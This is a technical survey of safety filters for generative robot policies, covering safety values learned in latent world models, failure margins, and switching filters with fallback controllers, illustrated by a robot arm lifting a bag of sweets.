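# Safety filters for generative robot policies: switching to a fallback, correcting actions, and removing unsafe behaviour modes

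## Generative robot policies and the safety layer placed over them

A generative robot policy is a controller that samples a robot's actions from a learned probability distribution. Engineers train it on demonstrations, usually recordings of a person steering the robot remotely, to turn camera images into motor commands. A safety filter is separate software that sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would lead to a failure, such as a collision or a spill.

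### From noise to an action chunk

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, took the technique behind image generators and applied it to robot motion. Their policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of consecutive actions, and every chunk starts out as random numbers. A neural network receives the latest camera images together with the noisy chunk and estimates the noise in it. The policy subtracts part of that estimate and repeats. With $\mathbf{O}$ for the observation, $\mathbf{A}^k$ for the chunk with $k$ rounds still to go and $\varepsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate, one round is

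$$\mathbf{A}^{k-1} = \alpha\left(\mathbf{A}^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(\mathbf{O}, \mathbf{A}^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. Training adds a known amount of noise to a chunk from a demonstration and penalises the network for the squared error in its estimate of that noise. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 rounds, but a faster sampling scheme let them use only 10 on the robot. Generating a chunk took about 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

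Flow matching is a close relative. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, mix a demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{A}$ with noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so that $\mathbf{A}^\tau = \tau\mathbf{A} + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and train a network $\mathbf{v}_\theta$ to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, $\mathbf{A} - \epsilon$. (They print this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own update rule.) At run time the policy draws fresh noise and takes ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

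$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\,\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}).$$

These ten steps involve no randomness, so for a given observation the starting noise alone determines which chunk the policy produces. The repeated passes take time, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tries starting from the actions the robot has just executed instead of from noise.

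The robot rarely executes a whole chunk. The π0 model generates 50 actions at once, and the robot carries out 16 of them on slower arms or 25 on faster ones before the model samples again from a new image. Policies generate actions in chunks partly because running the model for every command would be too slow. A robot running at 50 commands a second needs one every 20 milliseconds, but Black and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for a single run of π0 on a desktop graphics card. Chunks also make actions more consistent, since actions sampled one at a time can contradict each other. But executing a long chunk slows the robot's reactions. When Chi and colleagues varied the number of steps executed before resampling, eight worked best on most of their tasks. Between samples, the policy does not respond to new images. With π0 that gap lasts 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and if someone reaches into the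 workspace during it, only a separate mechanism can react.

### Two ways of doing a task become two modes

People solve the same task in different ways, so their demonstrations vary. In one of Chi and colleagues' test tasks, a robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and from some positions it can go round the block on the left or the right. A controller that predicted the average of the demonstrations would head for the middle and run into the block. The diffusion policy went left about as often as right, and kept to one side within each run. Two of the older methods favoured one side, and a third did not keep to one side within a run.

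Each of these routes is a behaviour mode, one of several distinct ways of doing the task to which the policy gives probability. The starting noise largely determines which mode a sample ends up in, though in a diffusion policy the noise added in later rounds can still move a chunk from one mode to another. *ACG* (2025), a paper on steering flow-based policies, reports that both diffusion and flow-based policies capture this variety in human demonstrations. The variety helps a policy complete tasks, but if one of the modes is dangerous, the policy can sample it in the same way.

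### The policies in use in late 2026

Most general-purpose policies are now vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with camera images. The start-up Physical Intelligence has built several, including π0 and π0.5, which are openly available. Its π0.6, described in *π∗0.6* (2025), generates chunks of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz with an 860-million-parameter flow-matching component. π0.7 followed in 2026, and in October of that year the company opened a test version of a hosted service for its newest models, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Nvidia's GR00T is in the same broad family. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested failure detectors on π0, π0.5, GR00T and OpenVLA, an older model that outputs one action at a time as a string of tokens. They also count world-action models, which predict future camera images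 together with the actions, as generative policies. Smaller diffusion policies for a single task remain common in research, and the main example below uses one.

### Why imitation gives no safety guarantee

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective as minimising $-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$, where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrated action $a_t$, given the instruction $l$ and the observations up to that moment. No term in it refers to harm, so a demonstration that ends in a spill counts as much as a clean one. Removing bad demonstrations helps, but Black and colleagues point out that a model trained only on high-quality data does not learn to recover from mistakes, because such data contain hardly any. They therefore start with broader,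 lower-quality data, and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 can learn even from failed attempts that are labelled as failures. Even a dataset with no bad demonstrations would cover only some of the situations a robot meets. In an out-of-distribution state, one unlike anything in the training data, the policy's output is a guess. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion policies as particularly error-prone in such states, and Huang and colleagues observe that even the strongest generative policies fail unpredictably, sometimes by committing to an irreversible action.

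### A bag of sweets

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. A robot arm has to pick up an open bag of small round sweets without spilling them. It has two cameras, one on its wrist and one off to the side. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The base policy is a diffusion policy that outputs actions in chunks of 16, trained on 215 demonstrations that a person recorded by remote control.

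Some of those demonstrations deliberately show the gripper lifting the bag by its closed end, so that the opening points down and the sweets spill. In the others, it lifts the bag by its open end and the sweets stay inside. The policy learned both modes. Nakamura and colleagues then picked three starting arrangements of arm and bag: the policy consistently heads for a spill from one, consistently grasps safely from another, and may do either from the third. Without a filter, it spilled the sweets in 62% of trials overall.

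A planted fault like this is simpler than most real ones, because the failure is easy to see on camera and the policy can already produce a good alternative. Success with the bag shows that a filter can steer the policy away from one known bad behaviour, but not that it can handle whatever might go wrong in a kitchen.

### Doomed before anything has spilled

The failure set is the set of states that count as a safety violation. In the bag example, these are the states in which sweets have already left the bag. Someone has to decide what belongs in the set, and for a different job it might include states in which the robot has collided with something or is pushing too hard against a person's arm.

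A state outside the failure set can still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. Suppose the arm has raised the closed end of the bag so far that the sweets are sliding towards the mouth. None has fallen yet, so the state is outside the failure set, but the arm cannot move fast enough to keep them all in.

The safe set excludes such states and contains only those from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever. A second or two earlier, when the gripper holds the closed end and the bag still lies flat on the table, the state is in the safe set, because the arm can let go or slide the bag sideways without lifting it. The grasp is wrong for the task, but the state becomes unsafe only when the arm lifts the bag. A check that only compares the current image with pictures of spills will raise the alarm too late, once there are sweets on the table, so a useful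 check has to look ahead. The next section defines the safety value, which expresses the result of looking ahead as a number.

The base policy performs the task; papers also call it the nominal or task policy. The fallback policy is a controller designed only to keep the robot safe. In the bag task, it might hold still or put the bag down, and it would finish the task only by luck. The safety filter takes the current observation and the base policy's proposed action, and returns the action the robot will execute.

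Checking one action at a time can be enough because of how the safe set is defined. From any state in the safe set, the robot can follow some sequence of actions that avoids failure forever, and the first action of that sequence leads to another state in the set. A filter that only allows actions that keep the robot in the safe set will therefore have such an action available at every later step. This argument holds fully when the filter has the true safe set and an exact model of how actions change the world. Neither is available for an object like a bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues learn both from camera images, and they acknowledge that this rules out a formal guarantee.

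### Where to intervene

The most direct place for a safety filter is after the base policy has proposed an action. A switching filter either passes the action or replaces it entirely with the fallback policy's action. An optimisation-based filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that meets a safety constraint, so the arm might still move sideways but no longer upward. Both need only the policy's output. Their weakness is that, as Römer and colleagues argue, a correction can push the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, and the base policy then has to continue from there.

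Another option is to sample several chunks from the policy. Each draw of noise gives a different chunk, so the system can draw a few dozen, score them for safety and execute the best. With the bag, some chunks may move the robot toward the open end, and the robot then executes a motion that the policy itself generated. This only works if at least one of the chunks is safe. From the starting arrangement where the policy consistently goes wrong, drawing more chunks may only produce different ways of grasping the closed end.

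A safety method can also steer the chunk away from danger while the policy is still generating it, at each of the ten or so rounds that generation takes. Römer and colleagues divide existing methods of this kind into two groups. The first group adds a cost gradient or similar guidance, which steers the result but doesn't guarantee that it meets the constraint. The second group projects the chunk onto a safe set or imposes a control barrier function (a limit on how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set). These methods give some guarantees, but in 2025 they still required too much computation to be used beyond simple systems or planning ahead of time.

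Finally, engineers can change the policy's weights, either by retraining it without the closed-end grasps or by editing it to make those grasps less likely. Li and colleagues would classify this as a training-time defence, whereas the other methods in this list act while the robot is running. Changing the weights adds no computation on the robot, but it provides no safeguard against spills that the retraining failed to prevent.

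Which of these methods a team can use depends on which parts of the system it can access. A customer of a hosted service like the one Physical Intelligence now offers uploads data, starts a fine-tuning run and receives actions through a gateway. That customer can filter the actions, sample repeatedly if the delay is tolerable, and influence the weights by choosing the fine-tuning data, but can change the denoising rounds only if the provider exposes them.

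### Two measures for every filter

A count of prevented violations is not very informative without the number of tasks the robot still completes, since a robot that never moves spills nothing. Nakamura and colleagues count a trial as a failure if there is a spill, a success if the robot lifts the bag safely, and a stall if nothing spills but the bag stays on the table. Stalls happen easily when the policy proposes to lift the closed end and the filter blocks the lift. The next image looks much like the last one, so the policy proposes the same lift again, and this can repeat until the trial runs out of time.

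A filter can also do harm by interrupting a motion that was already safe. The starting arrangement from which the policy always grasps the open end tests for this, because the filter must have caused any stall there. All the filters reduced spills to zero in these trials, so they differed only in how many bags the arm lifted. But each filter had only 60 trials. Even if one treats these as independent repetitions of the same test, zero spills in 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true spill rate of nearly one in twenty.

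## Defining failure and scoring how safe an action is

Before a filter can judge an action, its builder has to define failure in a form that software can evaluate. This is usually a margin function $\ell(s)$ that is negative for states in the failure set and positive for states outside it. Builders can write this function as a formula, learn it from labelled images, derive it from a reference picture or generate it from rules in plain language, but each method misses some hazards.

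### Distances and joint limits

A formula is enough to define a collision. For example, if a car must stay out of a circular obstacle with a radius of half a metre, centred at the origin, the margin $\ell(s) = p_x^2 + p_y^2 - 0.5^2$ is negative exactly when the car's position $(p_x, p_y)$ is inside the circle. For a joint limit, the margin can be the angle left before the joint reaches its stop. Such margins also show how close the robot is to failure.

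However, someone has to give the formula the shapes of the robot and the objects, and a perception system has to locate the objects in each new scene. This approach fails for the bag of sweets because the cameras cannot see where the sweets lie inside the bag and nobody has a practical equation for how a soft bag deforms.

### Labels on camera images

People recognise a spill easily even though they cannot write a formula for it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, an earlier paper from the group behind the bag experiment described above, trained a classifier to act as the margin. They recorded 1,300 trajectories of an arm and a bag: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills. They then marked by hand the images that showed a spill. A small network $\ell_\mu$ receives a compressed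 version $z$ of each image and outputs one number. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ \delta - \ell_\mu(z)) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\ \delta + \ell_\mu(z)).$$

A safe image adds nothing to this sum once its score exceeds $\delta$, and a failed one adds nothing once its score drops below $-\delta$. If $\delta$ were zero, the network could score every image as zero without penalty.

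The labeller only has to judge whether a failure is visible now, not whether one has become unavoidable. But the method needs recordings of failures. Spilling sweets 150 times is inconvenient, and nobody could collect recordings of blows to a person's head. The score also carries little information beyond its sign, because a bag about to spill and a bag lying untouched can both score just above $\delta$. Filters that correct actions by optimisation need a smoother margin. If the user later wants to forbid something else, someone has to label new images and train again.

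### A picture of what to avoid

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user change the definition while the robot is in service. In their example, a robot sweeps clutter across a table. At first it must keep objects out of one region, and later it has to collect them in that same region and keep them out of another. The user specifies the failure with a photograph of it. An encoder compresses the photograph into a vector $z_c$, and the margin of the current state is

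$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\operatorname{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c),$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The tildes mark an extra network, trained on labelled examples, that brings out the features relevant to failure. Agrawal and colleagues added it because similarity between the raw vectors often did not match what people consider similar.

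Here the failure set contains every state whose margin is at most a threshold $\delta$, rather than zero. The threshold is set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives cut-offs from held-out examples. The user labels pairs of images as similar or not. The method then sorts the margins of the $N$ similar pairs and uses the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest as $\delta$. With 99 similar pairs and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th. A new similar pair from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of falling within the failure set.

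A photograph shows one arrangement of objects at one moment. It cannot show that only an empty cup may pass over a laptop, or that the arm should slow down near a glass. It also does not specify which of its details matter, so that depends on what the extra network learned from its training examples.

### Rules in words

Such conditions can be stated in words. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, by Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to turn common-sense rules into geometric limits. The system builds a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and labels every object. For each pair of held object and nearby object, it then asks GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether some positions are unsafe (such as holding a cup of water above a laptop), whether the arm should approach with caution, and whether the gripper may rotate. If holding the cup there is judged unsafe,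 the software extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around it. The margin is then how far outside this surface the gripper is.

Brunke and colleagues checked the language model's answers against more than 50 constraints that people had written. When they asked about one pair at a time, the model recovered 99% of these constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct, so the robot would often avoid places unnecessarily. When they asked for everything at once, the model recovered 78%, and only 29% of its proposed constraints were correct. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since the team adjusted the prompt until it did well on their validation data.

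In teleoperation trials with a cup of water near some books, the robot broke a constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter, in 65% with a filter that used only geometry, and in none with the full system. The last result counts only violations of constraints the system itself produced, so it would miss any hazard the language model overlooked. The scenes were static, and the rules govern only where the gripper goes, how fast it approaches and how it turns, so they could not express when sweets start to slide inside a bag.

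*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) feeds a written instruction directly to the filter. The vision-language part of π0.5 encodes the camera images together with an instruction such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", and a single network scores actions for all such instructions. The instruction only selects the constraint, but the margin used in training came from exact distances in the simulator.

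They used distances because current models cannot yet detect failure reliably. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 250 images of failures and 250 of harmless scenes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy but identified only 56.4% of the failures, and two models identified none. Another identified 86% but also flagged 64% of the harmless images as failures. Even when trained on exact margins, the filter was weak. In a simulated pick-and-place task, it cut collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of episodes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test that drove the arm towards the named object, the collision rate rose from 26% to 52% when the scene contained objects that the filter had not seen in training.

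Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, need neither failure recordings nor hand-written shapes. They work with generators that turn a text command into whole-body motion for a humanoid robot. Each rule pairs a forbidden behaviour, such as aggressively striking another person, with whoever it protects. The generator itself produces an example of the forbidden motion, $x_{\text{unsafe}}$, and a harmless version of the current command, $x_{\text{safe}}$. The margin measures how far a motion $\hat x$ goes from the harmless example in the direction of the forbidden one:

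$$m(\hat x) = -\frac{\langle \hat x - x_{\text{safe}},\; x_{\text{unsafe}} - x_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\lVert x_{\text{unsafe}} - x_{\text{safe}}\rVert}.$$

The harmless example scores zero, and a motion halfway to the forbidden example scores minus half the distance between the two examples. A rule applies only if the camera detects someone the rule protects or the command resembles the forbidden behaviour. The robot may therefore punch a pillar, but not when a person is in view. While the generator refines a motion, the filter corrects each intermediate estimate that breaks an active rule.

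Yang and colleagues tested six rules on four generators, with 672 clips for each. They counted bursts of fast, outstretched limb movement as dangerous events, a measure independent of the margin. The filter reduced these events by 90% on three generators and 80% on the fourth. Between 88% and 100% of harmless motions either came through nearly unchanged or moved closer to the harmless version. The benchmark leaves out detection errors because the experimenters specified who was in the scene. However, a Unitree G1 robot with a real camera also stopped a punch when a person walked into view. Yang and colleagues prove that each exact correction shrinks the violation, but only as measured by the margin. The margin measures how closely a motion resembles an example and does not predict the motion's consequences, so a gentle gesture that knocks over a kettle would pass the filter.

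### From a margin to a safety value

A margin on the robot's state describes only the present, and a bag whose sweets are already sliding still has a positive one. The safety value $V(s)$ looks ahead. It is the lowest margin that the robot will meet from state $s$ onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s_0) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \ldots}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

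Here $f$ gives the next state when the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If $V$ is negative, every possible course of action ends in failure.

Comparing all infinite sequences of actions is impossible, but the definition splits into two parts. The lowest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the lowest margin from the next step on, whichever is smaller. The robot can no longer change the margin now. After it takes action $a$, the best it can still achieve is, by the same definition, $V(f(s,a))$. Therefore

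$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

Control engineers call this the safety Bellman equation, and the theory behind it Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

A simplified bag task with five states is small enough to solve by hand:

| State | Situation | Margin | Possible next states | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gripper open, bag on the table | 4 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 2 | gripper holds the closed end, bag flat | 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
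| 3 | closed end slightly raised | 2 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | sweets sliding towards the mouth | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | sweets on the table | −1 | 5 | −1 |

We first set every state's value equal to its margin, then apply the equation until the values stop changing. State 5 stays at −1 because the sweets do not go back into the bag. Every action in state 4 leads to state 5, so state 4 has value $\min\{1, -1\} = -1$. From state 3 the arm can still lower the bag and return to state 2, so state 3 has value $\min\{2, \max(3, -1)\} = 2$. States 1 and 2 keep their margins as values. Nothing has spilled in state 4 and its margin is positive, but its value is negative because a spill is now unavoidable.

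A filter has to score actions as well as states. The safety critic does this with

$$Q(s,a) = \min\{\ell(s),\ V(f(s,a))\},$$

and the value of a state is the score of its best action. In state 2, lifting scores $\min\{3, 2\} = 2$, so a filter that blocks negative scores allows it. In state 3, lifting further scores $\min\{2, -1\} = -1$, while lowering the bag scores 2. The filter lets the arm begin the bad lift and blocks it at the last point where lowering the bag still helps.

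### The discounted form

For state 5 on its own, the equation reads $V = \min\{-1, V\}$, which −2 or −100 would also satisfy. Starting from the margins avoids these false solutions, but a neural network in training has no such clean start. Builders therefore add a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

This version has exactly one solution as long as the margin is bounded, and repeated updates converge to it. The discount also makes the value more optimistic. With $\gamma = 0.9$, state 4 scores $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot (-1) = -0.8$ instead of −1. If a spill is unavoidable and $k$ steps away, with a margin of 1 at every step until then, the value is $1 - 2 \cdot 0.9^k$. This is negative at six steps but positive at seven, so a state that is certain to fail can count as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the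 value stays negative up to 68 steps before the spill, which is about four and a half seconds at 15 commands a second. Setting the filter's threshold somewhat above zero makes it intervene earlier. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on their robot, though they did so to account for numerical error and delay.

### Learning the value inside a world model

The five-state task came with a list of next states, but for a real bag, a latent world model has to predict them. Its encoder compresses camera images into a vector $z$, called a latent, and its transition model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Nakamura and colleagues used a pre-trained image model, DINOv2, as the encoder. It turns each image into 256 patches of 384 numbers each. They then trained a transformer on their 1,300 recordings to predict how those numbers change.

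They then froze the world model and learned the value by reinforcement learning inside it. Training starts from the latent of a recorded image, tries an action and takes the predicted next latent $z'$ as the outcome. Tabbara and colleagues write the training target for the critic as

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'} Q(z', a')\right\},$$

and the critic learns to reduce the squared difference between $Q(z,a)$ and $y$. Robot actions are continuous, so software cannot try them all to find the maximum. A second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the highest score, and it later serves as the fallback policy. None of this training spills any more sweets.

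The learned value can predict a failure before it happens. In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The learned value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks had begun to tip, but the failure classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when they lay flat.

### Missed dangers and needless refusals

A learned value can misclassify a doomed state as safe, and then the filter intervenes too late or not at all. It can also misclassify a safe action as dangerous, which may stall the task. Nakamura and colleagues measured both errors in the example of the car and the circular obstacle, where they could compute the true value on a grid. The value learned from images misclassified 1.4% of the doomed states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as doomed. For a value learned from the car's exact position, the rates were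 5% and 1%, so working from images shifted the errors towards caution.

A filter that detects danger well is useful only if its fallback can avoid that danger. The policy learned from images hit the obstacle from 10 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller would always avoid it. On the real bag, with a base policy trained to lift by the closed end, the filter reduced spills from 11 to 4 in 15 runs, and three of those four spills lost a single sweet.

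Gaps in the world model's data cause both kinds of error. When the team removed all right turns from the car's training data, the value classed as unsafe every state in which only a right turn would avoid the obstacle. The opposite error, letting a failure through, occurred with some unfamiliar bags. The filter trained on red bags of Skittles still prevented spills from green and purple ones, but it failed to prevent them with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With the classic M&M's it intervened, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar while the transition model mispredicted how they would move.

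### What the encoder discards

Some needless refusals come from the latent itself. An encoder trained to predict the next latent may discard details it does not need for this prediction, including those that reveal a hazard. If a safe state and a dangerous state have the same latent, every filter that uses this latent must treat them alike.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn this into a measurement. They take recorded transitions, each labelled as safe or as a hazard, and sort them into cells of similar latents and similar actions. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

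$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe transitions that sit in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards has to refuse all of these cells, and with them at least a share $D_0$ of the safe transitions. A cell with nine safe transitions and one hazard costs it all nine.

Their test is a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block in a random position. The encoders receive two small camera images and the ball's own position and speed, so only the images reveal the block. An action consists of five pushes. To label it, the simulator then brakes the ball, and any contact with a wall or the block before the ball has stopped makes the action a hazard. The data come from 3,000 episodes of random actions. Mootz and colleagues compare a world model trained without safety labels, a world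 model trained to predict the labels as well, and a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. On each latent they train the same small classifier, with a threshold that should let through 2% of hazards:

| Latent that the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
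| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. The ordinary world model retained almost no information about the block. Its filter failed to distinguish the dangerous scene from the safe one in all 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position.

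The overlap is a strict minimum only for filters that decide cell by cell. A trained classifier can draw distinctions within a cell, so the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, the ordinary world model's overlap drops to 84–86%. Lost information does not explain all the refusals. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it received the exact state, including the block's position, and it refused fewer with the separate encoder. Part of that encoder's advantage must be that its 20 numbers are easier to learn from. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the two world-model latents only once.

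### When the predictions are wrong

A latent that contains the hazard is still of little use if the transition model mispredicts its future, because the critic learns from those predictions. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the critic's output differs from its training target. Here the output and the target both came from the same wrong model, so they matched and the car crashed. UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, also crashed. It uses differences between several predictors as a warning, but they all made the same mistake.

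Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what happens next. At every step the world model predicts a latent $\hat z_t$, the camera then delivers the latent $z_t$, and the distance between them is the error. The filter keeps a running estimate $q$ of how large such errors get, which grows after surprises and shrinks when predictions hold. To judge the next action, it searches for the worst value near the predicted latent:

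$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z\rVert \le \min(q,\, q_{\max})} V(z).$$

When the model is accurate, the search region is small and the filter behaves normally. On the slippery patch, the model's error rose sharply, $\bar V$ fell, and the filter steered the robot away in time.

On a real arm, the team replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. They tested four filters on 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. All the filters rescued many failed throws under normal conditions. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the strongest competitor rescued half as many as the new method. Because a replay follows its recording whatever the filter does, these runs cannot show whether a policy would carry on sensibly after an intervention. In simulation, where a diffusion policy controlled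 the robot and had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the new filter left more episodes unfinished once the world model's predictions were disturbed. The search also raised the computation time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 available at 15 commands a second.

The method has a theorem that bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius. With the settings used on the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that this happens in no more than 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This bound is loose, and it applies to prediction errors rather than to failures such as spilled tomatoes.

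### Which guarantees survive

The earlier argument for checking one action at a time holds in full with the true dynamics and an exact, undiscounted $V$. When networks replace the dynamics and $V$, it holds at best inside the learned model. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved latent value would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In the filter they built, errors in the world model, the classifier and the value can also combine.

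Statistical guarantees hold up better, but they cover less. In *AnySafe*, the guarantee applies to the similarity score. Agrawal and colleagues then use the same threshold on the learned value, assuming that the value's errors are small. To calibrate the value directly, they would need to know from which states failure is truly unavoidable.

Mootz and colleagues calibrate the threshold for refusing an action. They use the classifier to score how dangerous each of a set of hazards not used in training looks, then set the threshold low enough that a new hazard has at most a 2% chance of scoring below it. With 598 such hazards, the threshold is the 11th-lowest score. This bound holds for any classifier, though a bad one leads to more safe actions being refused. If the fallback reliably keeps the robot in states from which it can recover, the chance of leaving those states in one step is also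 at most 2%.

However, the 2% is an average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it and still miss far more of one kind. The filter on the ordinary world model met it overall but accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The guarantee also requires new hazards to be statistically similar to the calibration hazards. In the maze, the calibration hazards came from random actions. A planner proposes quite different actions, and extending the guarantee to them remains future work. Finally, the guarantee covers only a single step. An episode in the maze can last 60 actions, and 60 risks of 2% add up to more than 100%, so the theorem sets no useful limit on the chance of an accident over a whole episode.

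## Building a filter that switches to a safe fallback

A switching filter combines the safety critic from the previous section with a threshold and a fallback policy. At every control step, the critic scores the action $a$ that the base policy proposes in state $s$. If the score is at least the threshold $\eta$, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action, $\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)$:

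$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge \eta, \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Switching to a safe fallback is an older idea than learned robot policies. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs a machine and a simple, well-tested controller takes over when the machine is about to leave the region where the simple controller could still keep it safe. Shielding later applied this arrangement to reinforcement learning, with a monitor that checks actions against formal rules and replaces forbidden ones. Reachability-based supervision monitors a safety value and switches to the safe controller as the value approaches zero. The filters in this section work the same way, except that their value comes from a network trained on camera images.

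Engineers call such a filter least-restrictive. With the exact safety value and a threshold of zero, it blocks only actions after which failure is unavoidable, and no filter that keeps the robot safe could block fewer. The name refers only to when the filter acts, and the change it makes can still be large because the fallback's action need not resemble the one it replaces. Nakamura and colleagues compared two filters that used the same critic on a simulated car whose turn rate can range from −2 to 2. When the switching filter acted, it changed the turn rate by 2.0 on average, half the full range, while a filter that corrected the action changed it by 1.1. Both kept the car clear of the obstacles in all 100 runs.

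The same thing happened on the real arm. The arm performed a fixed diagonal lift with its gripper holding the closed end of the bag. Only the upward part of that motion endangers the sweets, but the switching filter suppressed most of the sideways motion too.

### What the fallback does

The simplest fallback is to hold still. It needs no training, and anyone can check what it will do. But other objects can keep moving after the robot stops. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) simulate an arm that tilts an orange block so that a green block on top of it slides onto a blue one. If the arm freezes with the orange block tilted, the green block may still slide off and fall. The simulated car described above cannot use this fallback because it cannot brake.

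A fixed retreat, such as backing the arm out along the path it took, suits a robot that is pressing against something. It works only if the retreat direction is safe in every situation where the filter might trigger it. When an arm is holding the closed end of the bag, for example, moving up and away is the dangerous motion.

The third option is the learned actor from the previous section. It can lower the bag in one situation and let go of it in another. However, its actions are only as good as the critic that trained it, and it is harder to inspect than a stop command. In their first paper on the bag, Nakamura and colleagues also list a drawback of switching to it, which is that the filter does nothing until the last moment and then steers away from danger as hard as it can.

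The score has to match the fallback. The safety value $V$ assumes that the robot will act as safely as it can from now on. If the actual fallback only holds still, $V$ is too optimistic, because the filter may let the robot into a state from which a clever manoeuvre would avoid failure but holding still would not. The right score then comes from the value of the fallback itself,

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ V_{\text{safe}}\big(f(s, \pi_{\text{safe}}(s))\big)\right\},$$

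which is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it follows the fallback from $s$ onwards. This value is never higher than $V$, so a cruder fallback makes the filter intervene earlier and more often.

### Where the threshold sits

Builders usually set the threshold somewhat above zero, as explained in the previous section, but they have no common scale for choosing how far above. The filters discussed here use thresholds between 0.05 and 0.4, and the meaning of a score of 0.3 depends on how the builder scaled the margin and how well the critic learned.

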